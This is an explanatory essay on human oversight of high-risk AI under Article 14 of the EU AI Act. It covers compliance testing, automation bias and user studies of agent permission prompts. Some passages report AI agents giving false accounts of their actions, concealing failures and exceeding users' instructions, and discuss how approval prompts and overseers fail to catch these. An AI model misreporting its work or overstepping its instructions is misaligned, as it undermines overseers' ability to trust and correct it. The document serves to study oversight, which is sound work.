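The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as "high-risk", such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, meaning that a person monitors them and can disregard, override or stop them. The person does this through an oversight interface made up of displays, alerts and controls, so Article 14 is partly a rule about interfaces. It covers systems used in office work as well as those that control machines.

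Suppose a bank uses software to score and rank job applicants from their CVs. A recruiter compares the ranking with the CVs and decides whom to interview. If the software misreads a CV and omits ten years of experience, the recruiter is supposed to notice.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The table sorts the main requirements, as worded on 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The "provider" develops the system or puts it on the market, and the "deployer" uses it, as the bank does in the example.

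| Paragraph | Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools | Result without a measure |
| 3 | Oversight measures suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | Result without a measure, plus a division of duties |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations and detect anomalies | Result without a measure |
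| 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Result without a measure |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Result without a measure |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Prescribed function |
| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Prescribed function |
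| 5 | Two competent people separately confirm certain biometric identifications before the deployer acts on them | Prescribed procedure |

Paragraph 1 requires that systems can be "effectively overseen" but, like the opening of section 25.1302, gives no criterion or test. Paragraph 4 is weaker still, because it requires the provider only to supply a system with which overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the things listed. If recruiters can spot the missing ten years but rarely do, the provider can argue that it enabled them to do so.

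The clause on automation bias, which concerns a state of mind, is the hardest to interpret. A notice above the ranking that warns recruiters not to trust the score too much would arguably enable them to remain aware of the bias. But a recruiter who knows about the bias can still give in to it when tired, and miss an error that the applicant needs them to catch.

An inspector can check the stop function much more easily. The law requires the function but doesn't specify how to present it, as with the alerting functions that Congress required after the 737 MAX accidents. A button three menus deep might satisfy paragraph 4(e) but would be hard to defend under paragraph 1. The provider also has to decide what a safe state is. If the recruitment software stops after 300 of 500 applications, the safe choice is probably to discard the partial ranking, because it would omit the other 200 applicants.

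Paragraph 5 requires at least two people to check each match made by remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. The rule sets no standard for how well the checkers must perform. If each checker would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 1% of false matches get past both. If the same faces fool both people, the figure could be as high as 10%.

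A compulsory approval button has a similar weakness. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a gate, a person without whom the system cannot produce a decision, from a switch, a person who can change a process that otherwise runs by itself. A recruiter who must click "approve" for every shortlist is a gate. If she clicks without looking, the log records a human approval for every decision even though nobody has overseen any of them. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight means being prepared and able to intervene, which a compulsory click does not guarantee.

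Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as always done by a switch. That does not fit paragraph 5 of Article 14, which comes under the heading of human oversight but makes two people act as gates. This is not an error, because Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, but it means a provider cannot use their definition to decide what Article 14 covers. Their distinction between gates and switches is more useful for interface design, because inattention has opposite effects in the two cases. A recruiter who does nothing holds the shortlist back when acting as a gate but lets it through when acting as a switch.

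### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems listed by use (Annex III) | Recruitment, biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by EU product law (Annex I) | AI safety components of medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

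The regulation attributes the delay mainly to late standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place. It also lets providers keep selling a model without further certification if they lawfully sold or put into service one unit of it before the relevant date and the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all the relevant duties apply.

This rule works like the certification basis in aviation, but it is stricter about changes. The FAA applies current rules to the change and the areas it affects, while the AI Act applies them to the whole system. This prevents providers from doing what aircraft manufacturers did when they kept old alerting systems on new aircraft. But it also gives the provider of an older recruitment tool a reason not to improve its oversight interface, since a better display could count as a significant change.

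The Omnibus also weakened the duty on "AI literacy", on which oversight partly depends. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The duty now resembles what earlier sections called a management-based rule, because it requires effort rather than a result. Under the Act's preamble, overseers should still have the competence, training and authority for their role. In aviation, regulators can assume trained crews when applying section 25.1302 because other rules require pilots to qualify, but recruiters have no equivalent licence.

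Standards are supposed to fill in what Article 14 leaves open. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard is therefore the Act's nearest equivalent to an accepted means of compliance.

The European standard on oversight is still a draft. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. According to Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), an earlier plan covered oversight, logging and transparency in one document. AESIA issued its own guideline to help companies in the meantime. DIN says the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A standard that broad can hardly set one detection rate for both recruiters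 and radiologists, so that criterion will probably have to come from somewhere else.

The international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105), is further along and has reached the final steps before publication. It covers every type of organisation and the whole life of an AI system. Following its guidance would not by itself create the European presumption of compliance.

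### AI on flight decks and in medical devices

Article 14 applies to aviation only indirectly. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with how aviation authorities already certify aircraft. Medical devices are subject to both the Act and existing product law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit particular duties under the Act, including those in Article 14.

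Existing aviation and medical rules already apply to interfaces that present AI output, but they differ from Article 14. For example, if a flight-deck system uses AI to recommend a diversion airport, section 25.1302 and its European counterpart require the system to behave predictably. Article 14 requires that people be able to detect "unexpected performance", but it does not require the system to be predictable. Other articles of the AI Act cover accuracy and robustness.

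Requiring predictable behavior, as aviation does, is safer where designers can achieve it, because a pilot with ninety seconds to choose an airport has little time to check whether a recommendation makes sense. But a designer may not be able to predict how a large AI model will respond to every unusual CV. For such models, a predictability requirement would amount to a ban, and human detection of errors may be the only protection left.

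US medical regulation differs more on evidence. The FDA's guidance calls for user trials of every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm, while Article 14 does not require user trials. If an AI system marks suspected tumours on scans, these tasks would include rejecting a false mark and finding a tumour that the system missed.

A trial with 15 radiologists, the FDA's minimum, would show whether the marks are confusing, but it would be too small to establish how often radiologists catch the system's mistakes. If each radiologist saw one wrong reading and the true detection rate was 90%, the measured rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Overseeing AI largely means catching occasional errors among many correct outputs, and measuring how well people do this requires a much larger trial.

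### Checklists or experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to fall between two extremes. At one, an auditor works through a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have been made aware of their tendency to trust the output too much and whether a stop button exists. At the other, researchers watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override bad decisions accurately.

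Checklists are inexpensive and familiar to auditors, but a provider can tick every item while its overseers miss most errors. Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist has no natural end. Its writer could keep adding items on the overseer's skills, shift length or training, in any amount of detail. More items on training would do little to help an auditor find out whether recruiters catch misread CVs.

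Experiments directly measure how well people oversee an AI system through its interface, but planning and interpreting them takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Finding the best design may take several studies of each feature.

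Both methods also depend on standards that do not yet exist. Langer and colleagues warn that without them, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a provider can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. This uncertainty is worst for small firms without a compliance department, which may decide not to use AI at all.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist's result is not clear enough. That trigger would miss the dangerous case, in which the checklist gives a clear but wrong result, such as when an interface meets every item but leads people to agree without thinking. It would be better to decide based on how much harm a missed error could do and how novel the interface is. The FAA already asks for more rigorous evidence as novelty, complexity and integration increase, and an AI regulator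 could do the same without waiting for the checklist result.

### A checklist for recruitment software

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed checklist for the recruitment example, developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. The checklist turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and one of its annexes into 94 items and 488 questions, 40 of them about Article 14. A provider answers the questions with evidence such as test results and design documents, and tries to show that it satisfies every item.

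Some of the questions would improate almost any interface, because answering them would make designers consider points they may have overlooked. One question is how the system shows recruiters that two applicants' scores are too close to separate statistically. Without that information, a recruiter will probably treat third place as better than fourth when the difference is noise. Other questions are what happens to applications already processed when someone stops the system, how the system records overrides, and what happens when two overseers disagree.

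Other questions leave the provider to work out what the law requires. One is whether the user interface is "designed to support effective oversight and reduce automation bias". This restates the law, and every provider will answer yes. Another is what information the overseer receives to reduce automation bias, with confidence scores and explanations given as examples. An experiment is needed to find out whether a confidence score makes a recruiter more or less careful. A provider could display a confidence score of 97% beside every applicant and cite it as a safeguard, even if it made the bias worse.

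None of the 40 questions on Article 14 is about the share of errors that overseers catch. The closest questions are under Article 13, on transparency. They require the provider to explain how it verifies that recruiters interpret the output correctly, for example through surveys, and how often it tests whether people can interpret the system, perhaps by simulating misuse. A survey would be a poor choice because recruiters cannot report errors they didn't notice.

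Punzi and colleagues designed the checklist partly to make developers reflect, and they leave quantitative evaluation to future work, so it would be unfair to fault their project for these gaps. But the gaps matter if a regulator accepts a completed checklist as proof of effective oversight.

Their paper also shows a practical advantage of experiments. Many recruitment tools run on a language model from another company, which has to give the tool's provider only a summary of how it built the model. The provider may therefore be unable to answer some of the questions, such as whether the model's explanation for a score reflects how it arrived at that score. An experimenter doesn't need this information. If recruiters who read the explanations catch fewer misread CVs than recruiters who do not, the explanations are harmful in that interface.

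### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of the software's errors recruiters catch, and expects it to be around 90%. If d is the detection rate and w is the acceptable margin on either side, the number of errors the recruiters must encounter, at 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / w²

With d = 0.9 and w = 0.05, n is 138, or about 140. If 1% of the software's outputs are wrong, recruiters have to review about 14,000 outputs to see 140 errors. At two minutes each, that takes 467 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks for one person. As with the nurses and the infusion pump, the test needs more errors if all the results come from a few people.

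Comparing two designs requires a far larger sample. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an interface with which people detect 90% of errors from one with which they detect 85%, experimenters need about 680 errors for each design. At the natural error rate, that requires about 136,000 outputs across both designs. Langer and colleagues are right that such studies demand significant resources, and few providers could afford one this large.

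Someone also has to find the errors that the recruiters missed. If the recruiters catch 126 of 140 errors, the other 14 are among the nearly 13,900 outputs they accepted, or about one in a thousand. A small sample would probably contain none of them, so a second team would have to check almost every accepted output, more carefully than the recruiters did.

Planting errors solves both problems. The experimenters alter some correct outputs, for instance by deleting a degree from the software's summary of a CV. They know where each planted error is and can choose how common errors are. With errors in 10% of outputs, the recruiters need to review only 1,400, which takes about 47 hours. If each of the 40 checklist questions takes an hour to answer, the checklist takes 40 hours, so the experiment needs only slightly more working time, excluding planning and analysis.

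The test must also record how often recruiters reject correct outputs, because a recruiter who rejected everything would catch every error. The 1,260 correct outputs in the shorter test are more than enough to measure this rate.

### How planted errors change the way people look

The drawback is that recruiters in the test meet ten times as many errors as they will at work. This can change their behaviour even if they are equally attentive in both places. Suppose a recruiter notices something odd, such as a gap in an applicant's work history, that is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones. How likely the output is to be wrong depends on how common errors are:

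| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs needed for 140 errors | Reviewing time at two minutes each | Chance that an odd-looking output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,000 | 467 hours | 9% |
| 5% | 2,800 | 93 hours | 34% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 47 hours | 53% |
| 50% | 280 | 9 hours | 91% |

In the test with 10% errors, an odd-looking summary is wrong about half the time, so it is worth opening the CV. At the natural rate, the same oddity is harmless ten times out of eleven. Recruiters will learn this from experience and stop checking, which is reasonable given what they see but lets errors through.

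Attention probably makes the difference larger. People searching images for a target in laboratory tasks tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation, Baum and Laux write that monitoring demands sustained vigilance without the engagement of taking part. A planted error every 20 minutes or so supplies some of that engagement. Checking a summary against a CV differs from searching an image, so the laboratory results indicate the likely direction of the effect but not its size.

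An unadjusted test could therefore give a precise but incorrect result. If recruiters catch 90% of errors when one output in ten is wrong, but only 75% when one in a hundred is, the shorter test, with its higher error rate, will give a figure close to 90% even though the figure in actual use is 75%. Planting more errors would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Experimenters can check whether detection falls as errors become rarer by running the test at two error rates. If half the recruiters see 20% errors and the others see 5%, about 200 errors in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%. That takes 1,000 outputs in one group and 4,000 in the other, little more than a third of the 14,000. If detection does fall, the regulator should assume that it is even lower at a 1% error rate. If it stays the same, the shorter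 test is more credible, although the comparison could miss a small fall.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A provider that plants them itself may unintentionally choose mistakes that are easy to see. It would be better to draw them from errors the software has actually made and to have someone outside the project select them.

Experimenters cannot plant some failures in a single output. If the software ranks women slightly too low, each ranking may look defensible, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of applicants. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so experimenters would first have to choose one. They could then prepare monthly summaries, some with a built-in bias of known size, and see whether the person who reviews such summaries notices the bias. Because this tests a different overseer with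 a different display, a good result from the recruiters would not show whether the reviewer can detect bias.

The bank could also plant errors during ordinary work. If its recruiters review 300 outputs a day, including three with planted errors, they will see 140 planted errors in about 47 working days. They review at least as many outputs as in the longest test, but they would review nearly all of them anyway, and nobody has to search the other outputs for missed errors. The planted cases should be fictitious applicants, so that no real person loses an interview when a recruiter misses an error.

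Planting errors at this rate roughly doubles the number that recruiters meet, and recruiters may become more careful once they know about it. That would make a short trial misleading, but it is harmless if the bank keeps planting errors for as long as it uses the system, because the test conditions then match normal use. Article 14 allows this, since it lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

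## Whether performance-based certification suits AI systems

A bank can keep measuring how well its recruiters catch errors by continuing to plant them, but a regulator has to decide earlier whether to certify an interface, usually on the evidence of a short trial. Certification therefore relies on a prediction that other people will do about as well with the same interface for years afterwards.

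For a flight deck that prediction is often reasonable, because so much stays the same between the simulator and the airline. It depends on five conditions:

1. The system has a bounded function, so a manageable number of test tasks can represent the work.
2. Engineers know how the system can fail, so experimenters can reproduce the failures.
3. The users are a known group with known training, so the participants can stand in for them.
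4. The design stays the same after approval.
5. The information on display does not depend on the system that the user is judging, so the user has something to check it against.

Aircraft do not always meet these conditions either, as the 737 MAX showed, but engineers could work out what Boeing's simulator test had missed and add it. AI systems differ widely in how far that is possible:

| Condition | Tool that ranks medical scans | Car that asks its driver for help | General-purpose agent that asks for approval |
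|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | Yes | Yes, on specified roads | No |
| Known failures | Mostly | Only those the car detects | No |
| Known, trained users | Yes | Licensed, but rarely practised at taking over | No |
| Frozen design | If the regulator insists | If the regulator insists | Rarely |
| Independent information | Yes, the scan | Yes, the road | Often not |
| Does a performance test suffice? | Yes, with retesting | Only for requests for help | No |

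### Ranking medical scans

Suppose a hospital buys software that scores each mammogram for signs of cancer and sorts the queue so that radiologists read the most suspicious first. The score can be too high or too low, and experimenters can stage both errors using old scans whose diagnosis is now known. The radiologists are qualified and can check the score against the scan.

Radiologists may not judge a scan independently even when they can see it themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from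 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI gave false findings, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected. But a trial with mostly senior radiologists would overstate how well the software works for the junior radiologists who will use it at night, so the regulator should require separate results for each level of experience.

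Ranking software can also put an urgent scan too far down the queue, a mistake that a trial cannot detect if it presents one scan at a time. If 200 scans are waiting and the department reads 50 a day, a scan showing cancer that the software ranks last is not read until the fourth day, however well the radiologist then reads it. The trial has to run the whole queue and record the delays.

With these additions, performance-based certification suits the ranking tool, as long as the vendor has to test it again after changing it.

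### A car that asks its driver for help

Suppose a car drives itself on motorways and gives its driver ten seconds' warning when it needs help. At 110 km/h it covers about 300 metres in that time. Experimenters can test the warning by triggering it while drivers watch a film and recording whether they take the wheel and steer safely. The driver can also see the road without relying on the car's software to describe it.

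The users are a weaker point, because a driving licence does not show that a driver has practised taking over from software, and an owner may go months without being asked to. Test participants should therefore include owners who have not had a takeover request recently, and the experimenters should not give them a refresher beforehand.

A larger problem is that the trial covers only the failures that the car detects. Suppose the car asks for help in 95% of the situations it cannot handle, and drivers respond safely to 99% of the requests. In the other 5% of situations it drives on without a warning, and only a fifth of drivers notice in time. The share of situations that end badly is:

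0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 5%

About four-fifths of these bad outcomes happen without a request. The trial would show a 99% success rate, and even a perfect warning would only reduce the total rate of bad outcomes from 5% to 4%.

Drivers cannot be expected to make up for every failure of a car's automation. Baum and Laux give emergency braking as an example of a decision that happens too fast for a person to correct, although someone can set its limits in advance. A regulator should assess such functions as machinery and give the manufacturer no credit for the driver's ability to intervene. Performance-based certification of the interface suits the car's requests for the driver's help, but it is weak evidence that the car as a whole is safe.

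### An agent that asks for approval

A general-purpose agent is a language model that can use other software on a user's behalf, for example to read email, edit files or spend money. Many agents ask the user to approve risky steps. For these agents, the approval prompt is the main interface for oversight.

Such an agent fails the first two conditions by design. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures beforehand. Anyone can use the agent, and users can change the interface themselves. A regulator who ran a trial of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, would learn nothing about the 25% of interactive sessions that start with those prompts bypassed (Anthropic, *Auto mode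 is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. That figure alone does not show how carefully they review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than prompts.

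Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic sells the agent and used these results to justify replacing most prompts with automated review, so an outside replication would be valuable. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But as a second check, they were least useful where the software failed. They refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands the automated reviewer missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems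 themselves. Their review may work better than in the experiment if they see only a few such requests a day, but that would need testing.

Letting users set rules in advance does not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

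### Whether better displays help people catch errors

These results might only show that the prompts were bad. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask for permission without any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as one that named a script without showing what it would do.

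Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more informative prompts help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only if they know what the agent did earlier.

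Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
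| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from arranging the facts better is less certain. It was 8 percentage points after adjustment, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 20. With each of the last two prompts, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

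Even with the best prompt, nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests got through, and people would probably be less suspicious at work, where such requests are rarer. They would also be less patient, since 100 prompts at 33 seconds each take 55 minutes.

Results for explanations are less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations.

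| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall score improved even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors. The richer display made them follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. In 1,000 cases, they would follow correct advice 72 more times and wrong advice 21 more times. The richer display is better only if following wrong advice does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. If the AI were right 99% of the time and people behaved the same way, that threshold would rise to about 113. A regulator who sets one pass mark for overall accuracy in effect treats the two mistakes as equally harmful, probably without noticing.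 Separate limits for missed errors and needless overrides would be better.

Other studies also find that explanations do little for accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect even on confidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias among clinicians and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

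There is less evidence on displays of the AI's confidence. Participants in the *Varied Explanations* experiment felt surer of their decisions when the AI stated high certainty, which helps only if the AI is more accurate when it states higher certainty. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* suggests that confidence measures could protect young pathologists, but says the measures' effect on training still needs a long-term study.

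Overseers nevertheless ask for such features. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four design workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything and found this slow and frustrating. They then sketched interfaces with confidence scores, filters for borderline cases and, in one group, a chatbot with a human name. Two groups left out a button to accept each grade because it would draw people back into regrading.

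Faas and colleagues derived twelve considerations from these workshops and a theory of job design, and they describe them as points for reflection rather than prescriptions. That status is appropriate because the workshops did not measure whether any sketch would help people catch errors, and some of the wishes conflict with that goal. Faas and colleagues warn, for example, that a human-like AI may increase bias. But a regulator should also hesitate to prescribe controls, since a rule that overseers must confirm every output would have required the accept button that these groups removed.

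### What the experiments imply for the design of a test

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python work on six tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants fixed this hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it, so a regulator cannot use overseers' confidence as evidence of good oversight.

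The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a developer who chooses the test tasks can largely determine the result. Task order mattered too. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a trial full of obvious failures will make overseers look more alert than they will be when such failures are rare.

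More skilled programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience using AI agents did not. If that holds elsewhere, a regulator should define "trained users" by their knowledge of the work, and a short course on the agent will not be enough.

### When the system writes its own account

An AI agent may itself have written the log or summary that its overseer reads, but overseers often assume that such a text is a record like the trace from a flight recorder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza and some extras. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

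In a later trial, 12 people used a new display that listed a task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. People who correctly spotted an error did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But accuracy hardly changed, at 77% against 73%, and when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The trial was too small to settle the size of these effects, but a false tick could plausibly reassure someone.

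An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions. An overseer can look in the browser to see what the agent put in a shopping cart, but not why. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, acknowledge that explanations from generative AI may not be faithful to the process behind them. Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, add that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, or submit reports that conceal failures. Stated reasons may still help an overseer decide where to look, but a regulator should not accept an interface that works only when those reasons are true.

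A test can check for this by varying the account separately from the action. Some wrong actions would come with an accurate account, and others with a reassuring false one. Suppose overseers catch 80% of wrong actions in the first case and 20% in the second. If the account is accurate for 90% of wrong actions, they catch 74% overall:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If a new version of the model gives an accurate account of only 60% of wrong actions, the figure falls to 56%, although neither the overseers nor the screen has changed.

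A better remedy is a record that the agent cannot write. Hossain and colleagues built their prompts around a separate recorder, which logs the agent's commands and their effects and traces which files came from which. Software that used this record detected 89% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's instructions. When the software also blocked the action, the share of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. The recorder cannot log effects that it does not observe, so the design reports when evidence is missing instead of treating the action as safe.

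Physical results can provide an independent check too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The agents often found errors through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A user who asks an agent to reorganise a company's accounts may have no physical result to check.

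### Retesting after updates

An airliner's displays may stay the same for decades, while an AI developer can replace the model behind an interface overnight. Repeating the whole user trial after each replacement would take a lot of time. The recruitment test in the previous section took 47 hours of reviewing, so repeating it for monthly updates would take 564 hours a year, or about 14 working weeks.

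The developer can do much of the retesting without users by running each new version on a fixed set of recorded cases and comparing its errors, and its accounts of them, with those of the approved version. If the errors are of the same kinds and the accounts are as accurate as before, the old trial is still good evidence. If the model starts to make new kinds of error, or its accounts become less reliable, the developer should repeat the trial with users. A change to the display, or to which actions need approval, should also require a new trial.

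Monitoring in use can catch what this comparison misses, but it takes time. About 70 planted errors give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, if the regulator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. A bank that plants three errors a day needs about 23 working days to collect them. If the developer updates the model every two weeks, the bank will never have enough evidence about any one version. Ten banks that pooled their results would have enough in two or three days.

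The people overseeing an AI system also change. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people who rely on automation lose some of the skills they need to supervise it. If so, the results of a trial with radiologists who have always read scans unaided will gradually become out of date, even if the software stays the same. The regulator should set an expiry date for the user trial as well as requiring a new one after major updates.

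### Four positions on what to require

One position is that regulators should demand only results. The record of explanations supports this, since a rule requiring them might have made people worse at catching errors. But a result applies only to the work that the test represents, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on the subject use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Supporters can reply that the regulator should approve only what the developer has tested, such as an agent that pays invoices from one folder to listed suppliers, with software that blocks everything else. That is a good answer, but it turns the general-purpose agent into a bounded one.

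Others would prescribe a minimum content for every approval prompt: the exact action, the recipient, the user's original instruction and whether the action can be undone, all taken from a record the agent cannot alter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* offers some support, because people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more of these facts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues for showing whether an action can be undone, so that irreversible actions can carry a stronger warning. It also gives the main reason for doubt, that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. Longer prompts could make this worse. The best response is to require fuller prompts but fewer of them, only for actions that are hard to reverse. This is the most defensible starting point for general-purpose agents,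 because it does not depend on predicting every task.

A third group would combine a few prescribed facts with performance tests, retesting after updates and monitoring in use. This approach suits the scan-ranking tool and the car's requests for help. But it is expensive, especially for small developers to bear, and it lets companies keep grading their own work. A regulator can reduce the cost by matching testing to the possible harm, and can have an outside body choose the planted errors. Monitoring finds some failures only after they have hurt someone, so it cannot replace testing before approval when the harm would be severe.

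The most sceptical view is that oversight duties give false assurance. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They cite Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. They also cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, and in cases where the AI alone did better than the person.

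That average does not show that oversight is useless. Where the AI was not better than the person, the two together did better than either alone, and an average over ordinary decisions may hide the value of someone who stops a rare disaster. Removing the duty to oversee could also leave nobody with the authority to stop the system. But the sceptics are right that a regulator should not assume a benefit that nobody has measured. It can credit the developer with only the share of errors that people catch in a realistic test. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, people caught about one dangerous command in seven, so the developer would have to show that the agent is safe enough when the other six go through.
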